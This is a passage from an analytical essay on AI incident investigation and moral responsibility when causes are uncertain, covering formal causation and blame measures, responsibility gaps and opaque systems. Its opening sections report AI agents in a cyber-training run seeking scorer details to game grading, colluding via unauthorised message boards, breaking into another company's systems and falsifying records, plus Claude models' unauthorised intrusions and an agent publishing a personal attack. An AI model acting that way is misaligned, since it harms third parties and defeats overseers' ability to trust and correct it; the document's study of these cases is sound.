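The investigators drew part of their evidence from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They had other AI agents label the reasons in each chain of thought, allowing more than one label. The labelling agents listed information about the scorer as a reason for 97 agents, and solutions or other agents' records for 89. Since most agents mentioned both, these counts barely distinguish the two explanations. When the labelling agents had to choose a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and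 solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents' existing knowledge is more persuasive evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the answers the exercises required. But they believed, from reading a paper about ExploitGym, that the scorer would also check how they had got them. More stolen answers would have done little to solve that problem, while details of the scorer might have helped.

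The agents were wrong about the scorer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Their false belief may therefore be a but-for cause of the break-in. Running the same agents on the same exercises with an accurate description of the scoring would test this, but neither the investigators nor, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could run HPIM after the incident.

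The exercises themselves probably contributed too. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked in the way the exercise demands, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This is a correlation, and nobody reran the tests without those tasks. The impossible tasks alone also wouldn't explain why so many agents helped one another. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in some settings, which might explain it, but the inquiry's agreed scope prevented them from pursuing this.

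### Weak points in the record

The evidence about motives relies on chains of thought, which can leave out real causes. The 100 agents joined after the attack had started, so their reasons may differ from those of the few that started it. Some had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and no human could have read everything in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that went unnoticed for some time. They often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators didn't catch the agents lying about what they had read, but weren't confident that they would have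 noticed.

Using another company's model for some of the transcripts might have exposed errors specific to Sol, though people would still have had to check the results. The investigators checked samples by hand but found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. The agents had also falsified parts of some records. Every case the investigators found was small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot.

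### Who controls the evidence

In the goblin case, OpenAI had all the training records, decided which comparisons to make, and chose what to publish. It published a readable account in which it admitted a mistake, and it had little reason to mislead anyone about goblins. But no outsider can check the 76.2% figure or look for other rewards that had the same effect. If a lender's model had learned to refuse women more often, the same arrangement would mean that only the lender could judge its own training.

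After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to track such cases and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It had already documented 44 cases from several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder lists the access METR wanted, which goes well beyond what the investigators at OpenAI received.

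| Access METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Origins in training were out of scope |
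| For deeper inquiries, removing parts of the training data to see the effect | Origins in training were out of scope |

Removing a category of training tasks would be more informative than removing a single example, because it can reveal the group's combined effect, but it would be expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower one first. The August report could be that first stage, but only if a fuller inquiry follows.

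OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July as the period for the inquiry to cover, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. One, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the ExploitGym exercises had contributed to the misbehaviour. None was about how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore identify faults in the exercises but not in the training, where OpenAI's own decisions would have come under the closest scrutiny.

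OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It removed some details of how HPIM had been trained and used, and limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators were allowed to tell readers whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they stated that it hadn't, except where they noted otherwise. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

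Critics argued that an inquiry isn't independent when the company under investigation sets the scope, edits the text and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Some wanted AI companies to face something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. These are good reasons to doubt that the inquiry covered everything important, but weaker reasons to doubt its findings, since the investigators published an account of the motive that differed from OpenAI's first one, and OpenAI twice let them return for more data when they pointed out gaps.

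Even limited outside access can improve the evidence. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The AI agent it used for the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January.

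Redactions remain an obstacle. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different subject, the risks from automating AI research at Anthropic. It explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, while METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that heavy redaction "makes it harder for others to check METR's work" but defended it as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others speed up their own research.

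Both companies opened their records voluntarily. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much about the Hugging Face incident. METR can criticise a company that refuses access, but it can't impose penalties, so accountability also depends on institutions that can. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about such incidents before a US Senate subcommittee and stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congress and the courts can compel a company to hand over records, but they can't recover evidence that nobody kept.

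## Moral responsibility when the causes are uncertain

People may still want to know whom to blame when an investigation leaves the cause of an output in doubt. Philosophers usually hold, as Porter and colleagues do, that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had control over an action that caused it and a reasonable chance to foresee it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, calls these the control, causal and epistemic conditions. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that ignorance or lack of control excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it.

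Uncertainty about an AI system's output can put any of these conditions in doubt, depending on what nobody can establish:

| What nobody can establish | Conditions in doubt | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Causal | Did the credit bureau's false entry cause the refusal? |
| How the model used them | Causal, control | Did the model ever use her income, and could the developer have stopped it? |
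| What in training led to the behaviour | Causal, epistemic | Did the choice of past borrowers produce Rule A, and could the developer have known it would? |
| What effect the deployment settings had | Causal, control | Would a different cut-off have got her the loan, and who could have changed it? |

Responsibility also depends on who is uncertain and when. An investigator who can't tell afterwards which entry caused the refusal has a reason to withhold judgement, but her doubt doesn't make either data firm less responsible. A firm does have an excuse, though, if it couldn't have known beforehand that a false entry might lead to someone being refused a loan.

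### What counts as a cause

Under Rule A, either the false missed payment or the false low income was enough for the refusal, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. (Rule B requires both.) The best-known attempt to improve on the test is the definition of actual cause that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Halpern and Pass summarise a cause as something that passes the but-for test when some other true fact stays fixed.

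The definition applies to a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. Let *P* be 1 if the file contains a missed payment, *L* be 1 if it contains a low income, and *R* be 1 if the lender refuses. Rule A is then *R* = max(*P*, *L*), and Rule B is *R* = min(*P*, *L*). In a model *M* and circumstances *u*, a fact or set of facts *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome *φ* if it meets three conditions:

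1. *X* = *x* and *φ* both happened.
2. There are other variables *W*, with actual values *w*, and a different value *x′* such that

$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\;W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of *X* meets condition 2.

The formula means that *φ* would not have happened if *X* had been different and *W* had stayed as it actually was. If *W* is empty, this is the but-for test.

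Under Rule B, correcting either the missed payment or the low income leads to an approval, so each is a cause. Under Rule A, correcting one entry while keeping the other at its actual, false value changes nothing. The refusal disappears only if both entries change, so the cause is the pair, and each entry is part of a cause. In the 2001 and 2005 versions, each entry is a cause by itself, because an investigator may imagine that the other entry was correct. Halpern sees merit in both results. The older versions are closer to what people ordinarily call a cause, but the new one distinguishes Rule A from Rule B.

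Keeping facts fixed matters most when one cause gets in first. Suppose the software checks payments before income and stops at the first black mark, so it refused the applicant without ever reading her income. It gives the same answer as Rule A for every possible file. But now there is an extra fact to keep fixed, which is that the income check did not refuse her. If that stays true and the missed payment disappears, so does the refusal. The missed payment is therefore a cause on its own, and the low income isn't even part of one. (Halpern's example has two children throwing rocks at a bottle, which breaks when the faster rock hits it.)

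Whether the payroll firm is causally responsible can thus depend on the order in which the software runs its checks. Finding out that order requires inspecting the software's internals, because rerunning the model on corrected files gives the same outputs either way.

The verdict also depends on how much detail the causal model includes. Suppose the software reads both entries and labels each refusal "payment only", "income only" or "both". If the causal model has a variable for each label, each entry becomes a cause by itself under Rule A, because correcting the missed payment removes the refusal when the "income only" label is fixed at its actual value, off. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that someone who includes the labels must care how the refusal came about, as well as whether it did. But people who use the same definition can then disagree about the cause if one of them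 describes the process in more detail. Halpern claims only to have shown that the definition is useful, not to have proved it right.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Being a cause is all or nothing, but some causes are closer to being decisive than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a number from 0 to 1. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0, and a cause gets

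$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any single vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 definition, so each false entry is a cause under both rules. Under Rule A, the missed payment becomes decisive only after someone corrects the income, so *k* is 1 and each entry has a degree of 1/2. Under Rule B, each entry is already decisive and has a degree of 1. SHAP gave each entry one half under both rules, so only the degree of responsibility distinguishes the rules. But the degrees add up to 2 under Rule B, so nobody could use them directly as shares of a bill.

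The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knew them. The degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations *s* that the agent considered possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was:

$$\text{degree of blame}=\sum_s \Pr(s)\times\text{degree of responsibility in }s$$

Suppose that when the credit bureau recorded the missed payment, it knew that the file already contained a false low income, and it thought Rule A and Rule B equally likely. Its degree of blame for the refusal is

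$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12+\tfrac12\times 1=0.75$$

A real bureau would rarely know what else was in the file. If it thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the file also showed a low income, its degree of responsibility under Rule A would average 0.95, because the missed payment would usually be the only reason for the refusal. Under Rule B it would average 0.1, because there would usually be no refusal. The bureau's degree of blame would be the average of the two, 0.525.

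Neither calculation requires finding out which rule the model used. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten, in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This is convenient when investigators never find the cause, but it gives the nine marksmen who harmed nobody the same degree of blame as the one who killed the prisoner.

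The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs go into the calculation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If the doctor thought the drug was safe for everyone, he didn't consider a death from it possible, so his degree of blame is 0. If he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, his degree of blame is much higher when calculated from the beliefs he ought to have had. The formula can't determine which beliefs to use, and they expect lawyers to argue about that in court.

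The same arithmetic can help when a change made a harm more likely but nobody can tell whether it caused the harm that occurred. Chockler and Halpern describe a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour then catches a cold, the farmer's degree of blame, calculated after the event, is 1/3, because ten of every thirty such colds would not have happened without the spraying.

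A lender might reason in the same way if retraining its model had raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 20% to 30%. But the farmer's example assumes that insecticide never prevents a cold, whereas a retrained model may stop wrongly refusing some people and start wrongly refusing others. If the new model wrongly refused none of the people the old one had wrongly refused, retraining would have caused all the current wrongful refusals. The share caused by retraining could therefore be anything from 1/3 to 1.

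### What the numbers leave out

The calculation behind the bureau's 0.75 degree of blame uses only the entry's effect on the refusal and the bureau's beliefs about that effect, so the result is not a finding of fault. It would still be 0.75 if the applicant really had missed the payment and the bureau had recorded it correctly. It also doesn't depend on whether the bureau had a duty to check the entry, took reasonable care, or meant to harm the applicant. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility.

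A cause can also become less critical for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. If a lender refuses anyone with a single negative entry, two false entries each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and ten each have a degree of 1/10. The bureau's degree of responsibility falls as other firms make more mistakes, though its own mistake is no smaller.

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility also don't reflect the size of each contribution. They imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2, although by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either person had dumped nothing. They suggest weighting contributions by size, but their weighted formula still gives both people 1 here.

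### Making a harm more likely and causing it

Beckers also uses causal models but defines responsibility differently. The causal condition builds on the NESS test (*necessary element of a sufficient set*). It requires a chain of NESS causes from the action to the outcome, and an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome along the same chain or part of it. This condition is called *counterfactual NESS*, or CNESS, and its second requirement removes some odd results. Suppose one assassin holds her fire and another assassin shoots and kills the victim. Holding fire can count as a cause of the death under the plain NESS test, because it left the victim standing in the way of the other assassin's bullet, but it doesn't count as a cause under CNESS.

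Like NESS, CNESS counts each false entry in the loan file as a cause under both rules. It differs more sharply from Halpern's 2015 definition in cases like this one: Anna loads Ben's gun, Ben doesn't shoot, and Carl, who shoots only if Ben doesn't, kills the prisoner. Halpern's definition makes loading the gun part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if Ben had pulled the trigger of an unloaded gun. Beckers considers this result a mistake, and CNESS avoids it.

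The epistemic condition deals with the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. An agent meets it if she believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made her less likely to be a cause of it. Suppose the credit bureau was certain that the model followed Rule A and that the low income was already on file. The bureau's entry couldn't make a refusal more likely. But by leaving the entry out, the bureau could have avoided being a cause of the refusal without making the applicant worse off, so it is responsible.

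Beckers puts the probability of the harm ahead of the probability of causing it because the two can move in opposite directions. In one example, an assassin flips a switch that raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. Because of the bomb's wiring, flipping the switch has a 40% chance of being a cause of the explosion, while leaving it alone has a 60% chance. Someone who cared only about not being a cause would therefore flip the switch, even though doing so makes the explosion certain.

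Beckers's degree of responsibility adds the increase in the probability of the harm to *α* times the increase in the probability of causing it. The weight *α* expresses how much causing a harm matters beyond making it more likely, and Beckers leaves its value open. For the bureau that thought the two rules equally likely, the false entry raised the probability of a refusal from 0.5 to 1 and the probability of causing one from 0 to 1, so the bureau's degree of responsibility is 0.5 + *α*. Whether that is more or less than Chockler and Halpern's 0.75 depends on the value of *α*, which is a moral judgement that can't be derived from a causal model.

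This number doesn't measure fault either. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. Beckers intends the definition to cover AI systems as well as people, and assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. Porter and colleagues, who hold that AI systems can't be morally responsible, would reject that assumption. For people, a bigger difficulty is that the epistemic condition relies on the agent's own beliefs. A bureau might escape responsibility by neglecting to consider how lenders use its records.

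### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI systems can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap* in 2004. Lang and colleagues reduce his argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an AI system can learn and adjust itself during use, people find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control and predict what it does.
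2. A human being can be morally responsible for what an AI system does if and only if people can control and predict it well enough.
3. Therefore, when people can't control or predict an AI system well enough, no suitable human being is responsible for what it does.

The lender's model doesn't learn during use, since it always gives the same answer for the same file. But people who can't follow how a fixed model works may be unable to predict it either. Lang and colleagues apply the argument to opaque medical systems. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He defers to the system and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer.

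The weak point is premise 2, because "predict" can mean two things. Nobody could have predicted that the system would be wrong about this patient, but the hospital could have known how often it was wrong. If a system misdiagnoses 2.5% of scans, a hospital that runs 10,000 scans should expect about 250 errors, even if nobody can say which scans it will misdiagnose or why.

Premise 2 is false if it requires people to predict each output, because it would then excuse drunk drivers, who can't predict which journey will end in a crash. It's plausible if it requires people to have only a rough idea of how often and how badly a system fails, but then premise 1 is false of any system whose failures somebody has measured properly.

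### Knowing the risk without knowing the mechanism

People are usually to blame for a harm only if they knew about the risk or culpably failed to find out about it, but they need not have known the mechanism. Lang and colleagues cite Alex London's observation that doctors routinely prescribe drugs without knowing how the drugs work. A doctor who knows that a drug seriously harms one patient in fifty can't excuse a careless prescription on the grounds that nobody knows how it causes the harm. Similarly, the lender can know that false entries lead to wrongful refusals without knowing whether its model follows Rule A or Rule B. If it gives applicants no chance to correct their files, it may be at fault whichever rule the model follows.

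The mechanism matters when an estimate of the risk depends on it. An error rate measured at one hospital may not hold at another with different scanners. People who don't know what the system responds to will struggle to tell when the rate is no longer reliable, and to prevent the same error from recurring.

Even someone who knows the risk may be justified in taking it. The radiologist had good reason to think the system was more likely to be right than he was. Some philosophers conclude that he did nothing wrong if deferring to it met the accepted standard of care. Lang and colleagues object that this assumes meeting a clinical standard makes an act morally permissible. But they also ask what more anyone could expect of him if he had no way to find out why he and the system disagreed.

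The hospital may have had better options than the radiologist. In tests, Google's system for reading mammograms did better than American radiologists on average, but it sometimes missed a cancer that all six radiologists found. If the hospital had required a second human opinion whenever a radiologist and the system disagreed, the patient might have lived. Lang and colleagues doubt that such a policy will still make sense as the systems improve.

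### A harm that nobody foresaw

An error rate covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to count. Suppose the lender also uses a language model to write its refusal letters. It gives the model applicants' bank statements, which include payments to clinics, and the model's choice of words varies with those payments. Applicants post their letters online to ask for advice, and a blackmailer learns to tell from the wording who has paid a clinic. Suppose also that nobody had imagined such a leak and no existing test would have found it.

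Some philosophers trace responsibility back to whoever decided to use the system. Lang and colleagues report Ezio Di Nucci's view that if a hospital has an AI system allocate scarce resources by a weighted lottery, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. This view is convincing when the system does what its users intended. In the case of the letters, tracing shows that the lender's decision was a cause of the blackmail and that the lender controlled that decision. But it doesn't show that the lender could have known about the danger, which is also necessary for blame.

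But ignorance can itself be blameworthy. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term *benighting act* for an act by which people culpably leave themselves knowing less than they should when they later act. A lender that skips a standard privacy test and then leaks data can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know. Lang and colleagues argue that adopting an opaque medical system is also benighting, because doctors lose insight into the basis for their diagnoses, and that declining to adopt one is benighting too, because it leaves doctors with human error and bias. They conclude that people will be culpably ignorant of something whichever they choose.

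That conclusion is hard to accept. If every option leaves people ignorant of something, they are to blame for their ignorance only if they could reasonably have done more to reduce it. By assumption, no test would have revealed the leak in the letters, so the lender was not to blame for its ignorance until the first victim complained. If it kept sending the letters after that, it would have no excuse. Similarly, OpenAI's blame for the break-in at Hugging Face depends partly on what it knew by July about the unauthorised message boards its agents had been using since May.

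Another reply is that people who know they can't predict a system already know of a risk. This reply fits the case of the letters better than the others do. Even without foreseeing blackmail, the lender could have realised that a model doesn't need records of clinic payments to write a refusal letter. Withholding the bank statements would have prevented this leak and many others. Small trials, good records and a way to switch the system off also limit harms that nobody can identify in advance. If the lender neglected such precautions, it is to blame for that. Whether it is also to blame for the blackmail depends on how broadly one describes the harm, because a leak of private data was foreseeable but a code hidden in word choice was not.

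If the lender took every reasonable precaution and the leak happened anyway, nobody is to blame. This kind of responsibility gap can exist, but it's much narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. It also isn't unique to AI, since people sometimes die from drug reactions that no trial could have detected.

The victims may still need someone to answer to them. Lang and colleagues propose that those who build and use opaque medical systems should voluntarily take on responsibility for harms that aren't their fault. Hospitals and their staff would explain diagnoses to patients and make amends for past harm, and developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them from recurring. They think refusing would be wrong because everyone involved chose to use a system that they knew would leave gaps in responsibility. They leave open whether the proposal would work outside medicine. It would give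 patients someone to turn to, but a voluntary arrangement is least dependable when accepting responsibility would be expensive.

### The problem of many hands

Blame can be hard to assign when many people contributed to a harm, which is known as the *problem of many hands*. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, along with treating harmful faults as mere bugs, blaming a scapegoat, and owning a system without accepting liability for it. The problem can arise even when investigators have found every cause. The credit bureau, the payroll firm, the developer and the lender might each have made only a small mistake, and each could blame the others.

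Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, studied how accountability for AI fails. They analysed 15 papers and then re-examined 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees brought a technical perspective, seven a legal one, and seven a sociotechnical one, which considers technology together with the people and institutions around it. The researchers identified 20 mechanisms and grouped them into nine categories. Four of the mechanisms are versions of many hands:

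- Inside an organisation, teams and managers share responsibility until no one person has to answer for the result.
- Responsibility also gets lost between organisations, through outsourcing and long supply chains. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier.
- AI systems train other AI systems or start up new agents, so the list of contributors keeps growing.
- Powerful companies set the rules that are supposed to bind them.

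Other mechanisms make these worse. The person who is formally responsible may have no authority to intervene, and knowledge of a system can be lost when its developers hand it over. People building AI systems were also often unaware of the professional standards that applied to them, a mechanism that emerged from the interviews but was missing from the papers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the mechanisms reinforce one another. Every boundary between companies brings trade secrets and gaps in documentation, which make causes harder to trace, and gives each company someone else to blame.

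Nguyen and colleagues then turned their 20 mechanisms into questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had presented itself online as human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 mechanisms.

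That score is less striking than it looks. Three of the questions are whether the system is a legal person, has the characteristics of a natural person, and can understand or learn from consequences as people do. The answer to each would be no for any current AI system, by the researchers' own reasoning. They also relied on three public sources about a single, unusually autonomous system, and used interview questions written for a different purpose.

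Nguyen and colleagues looked for conditions under which accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". But they accept that people could overcome most of the conditions they found by applying existing measures or by changing rules, liability or incentives. Their clearest example of one that nobody can overcome is that AI systems can't experience punishment or remorse. That prevents people from holding the AI system itself to account, but not its developers or users.

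Many hands can also hide a fault in the way somebody combined them. Suppose a lender buys data from 20 firms and refuses anyone with a single black mark. Each firm wrongly gives a black mark to 1% of applicants, and the firms' errors are independent. The proportion of applicants with otherwise clean files whom the lender will wrongly refuse is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

Each firm can truthfully say it is right about 99% of these applicants. The lender chose the number of firms and the rule, so it is in the best position to see the combined risk. It can calculate this risk without knowing which firm's mistake caused any particular refusal.

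## Whether people can answer for results they cannot fully explain

A scientist who publishes a finding should be able to say why others should believe it, and so should a loan officer who writes "poor credit risk" in a file. If an opaque system produced the claim, perhaps nobody can. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly in relation to science. Much of the discussion responds to Koskinen, who holds that the usual account of how scientists may depend on one another doesn't extend to opaque AI.

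### An argument from trust

Koskinen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists who work together have to trust one another, and mere reliance isn't enough.
2. To trust a result rationally, scientists need someone who can take informed responsibility for the way it came about.
3. When an essentially opaque AI application produces a result, there is no such person.
4. Therefore, the usual account of trust in science can't explain why scientists may accept results of this kind.

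Premise 1 goes back to the philosopher John Hardwig, who pointed out in 1985 that members of a research team can't check everything their colleagues do. A biologist may not know enough statistics to check a colleague's analysis even if she has the time. She relies on his skill, but she also trusts him not to invent data. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by saying that only trust can be betrayed. A colleague who fakes an experiment betrays the team, while a shelf that collapses only disappoints its owner. Koskinen calls the claim that science depends on such trust relationships the *necessary trust view*. Scientists keep records, train one another and review one another's papers, so the trust is not blind, but these safeguards only work if the record-keepers and reviewers are honest.

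Premise 2 covers instruments as well as colleagues. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders who made it, and a scientist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who do.

Premise 3 brings AI into the argument. Humphreys defined essential opacity relative to a particular person, which leaves open whether somebody else could understand the process. Koskinen's argument requires the stronger claim that nobody could understand it, a condition Boge and Paul Grünke call *fundamental* opacity.

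Not having such a person matters most when a result depends on a moral choice. Koskinen gives the example of image classification. Heather Douglas, whose work she cites, showed in 2000 how such choices arise in research on whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists checked slides of rats' livers for tumours, and some slides were borderline. Counting those as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless regulation, while dismissing them could leave people exposed to a poison. A pathologist can say how she treated the borderline slides, and others can object. If a machine-learning classifier does the job, its training determines how it treats those slides, and nobody can state the criteria.

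Developers do make one of these choices openly when they set the score above which a slide counts as showing a tumour. A lower cut-off catches more tumours but causes more false alarms. However, developers don't choose what raises a particular slide's score.

One way to defend the usual account would be to treat a scientist and her AI system as a single agent, so that she answers for its results as she answers for her own memory. Koskinen considers several versions of this idea. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human to be able to respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss a subtler error. Andy Clark drops the requirement, since people don't usually monitor their own memories either. But science has stricter standards than everyday life, and historians don't accept recollections as evidence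 without question.

### Understanding a system or controlling it

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) first replies that a lot of AI-based science doesn't need opaque models. Logistic regression and small decision trees are transparent, and when the data consist of meaningful features, they are often about as accurate as more complex models. This helps a lender with data on incomes and missed payments more than someone classifying photographs, whose raw data are pixels.

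Peters's main objection to Koskinen is that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works internally or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He thinks Koskinen's argument needs the first, stricter meaning, and he rejects that meaning with two counterexamples.

A three-year-old's brain is more complex than any existing AI system, and the child's parent often has no idea why the child did something. Yet people hold the parent responsible for the damage the child does, and the law often does too. Full understanding therefore can't be necessary for responsibility.

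This shows that people can answer for harm done by something they don't understand, but not that they can vouch for its claims. A mother may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window without being able to confirm her son's story that the dog did it. She would need other evidence for that, such as glass in the dog's fur.

The other counterexample is researchers' own thinking. Koskinen accepts that it is not fully transparent even to them, because nobody is aware of every background assumption behind their own work. If taking responsibility for a conclusion required knowing everything that led to it, no researcher could take responsibility for their own conclusions, which Peters calls absurd. This example is harder to dismiss because it is about vouching for claims.

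Peters also worries that the stricter meaning would excuse developers. A company could say that nobody can take full responsibility for its system because it is opaque, even though the company chose the design, the data and the tests.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) quotes her published response to this worry. She distinguishes *informed epistemic responsibility*, the ability to vouch for a result because one knows how it came about, from moral and legal responsibility, which don't generally require that ability. Developers can therefore be to blame for releasing a tool whose results they can't vouch for. Peters replies that this only moves the problem, because developers could now deny epistemic responsibility. He thinks they are epistemically responsible too, because they control how accurate their systems are and how thoroughly they test them.

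Her distinction still holds despite this answer. Having to answer for a claim is different from being able to answer for it. A student who copies an essay still has to answer for what it says, and she is in a worse position if she can't explain it. In the same way, a developer who admits that nobody can explain a classifier's labels still has to answer for them, and his admission gives other people a reason to doubt the labels and to ask why he released the classifier.

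### Reasons that other people can check

A natural answer to the argument about self-opaque researchers is that scientists don't justify their conclusions by describing their own thought processes. A mathematician's proof is no worse if she thought of the theorem in a dream. Koskinen makes this point in her first paper. A scientific justification has to be public so that others can examine it, but it doesn't have to retrace the thinking that led to the claim. With an opaque system, there may be no independent justification of this kind, only a rough reconstruction of what the system did.

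Her 2024 response, as Peters quotes it, applies the point to large collections of data. Someone has to be able to "describe, upon request, the basis of the classifications used" and explain the criteria for individual cases. Post-hoc explanations, which analysts construct after the system produces its output, don't allow this, and they don't give researchers "even the theoretical possibility" of checking whether the decisions were morally and socially acceptable.

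Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who concludes from a scan that a patient has Alzheimer's disease. She points to amyloid plaques (protein deposits associated with the disease) in a certain region of the brain, and adds that she trained on thousands of patients' scans and that all her previous classifications have been highly accurate. These are good reasons, though neither she nor anyone else can be sure that nothing else influenced her. An AI system with an explanation tool can in principle provide similar reasons by highlighting part of the scan and reporting details of its training and accuracy.

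The comparison between a radiologist and an AI system works for training and accuracy, which are evidence of reliability in both cases. The plaques are a different kind of reason, because a colleague can look at them and judge whether they support the diagnosis, even if a hunch about the patient's age actually prompted it. When an explanation tool highlights plaques, a radiologist can judge them in the same way, and the diagnosis then rests on evidence she can vouch for herself. But if the system is responding to a pattern that no radiologist recognises as a sign of disease, the highlighted area shows her where the system found something and gives her no reason to believe that the patient has Alzheimer's.

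The example also shows that the radiologist can vouch for a diagnosis without being able to explain what caused the system to produce it. She can be right about the plaques even if she is mistaken about how the system reached its diagnosis, since it might have relied on a label in the corner of the scan. Her independent evidence justifies this diagnosis, but not accepting the system's next one unchecked.

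To find out whether a highlighted feature really influenced the system, Peters proposes combining six checks:

| Check | What a developer does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Uses LIME on different models trained on the same data | Whether the explanations match |
| Comparison | Uses several attribution methods | Whether they highlight the same features |
| Perturbation | Hides the highlighted features | Whether performance declines |
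| Causal inference | Changes chosen features to create counterfactual cases | Whether the output changes |
| Robustness | Adds noise or uses other subsets of the data | Whether the predictions and explanations stay stable |
| Sensitivity | Slightly alters the highlighted features | How far the output moves |

Perturbation, causal inference and sensitivity analysis intervene on the inputs, so they test influence directly. The other checks measure agreement or stability, which is weaker evidence because attribution methods can agree with each other without matching the effects of interventions.

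Together, the checks let a developer vouch for specific claims, for example that changing a patient's recorded sex doesn't change the label. This refutes the idea that nobody can ever check whether a system's classifications are morally acceptable. But the checks don't meet the demand for the criteria behind every individual label. Developers can only test for influences they think of, and changing one feature at a time misses some of those, as under Rule A.

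Peters says post-hoc explanations don't have to be perfectly accurate, because science often benefits from simplifications such as frictionless planes in physics. But a physicist knows she has left friction out and can add it back to see how much it matters, while someone reading a post-hoc explanation may not know what it leaves out.

### Relying on a well-tested system

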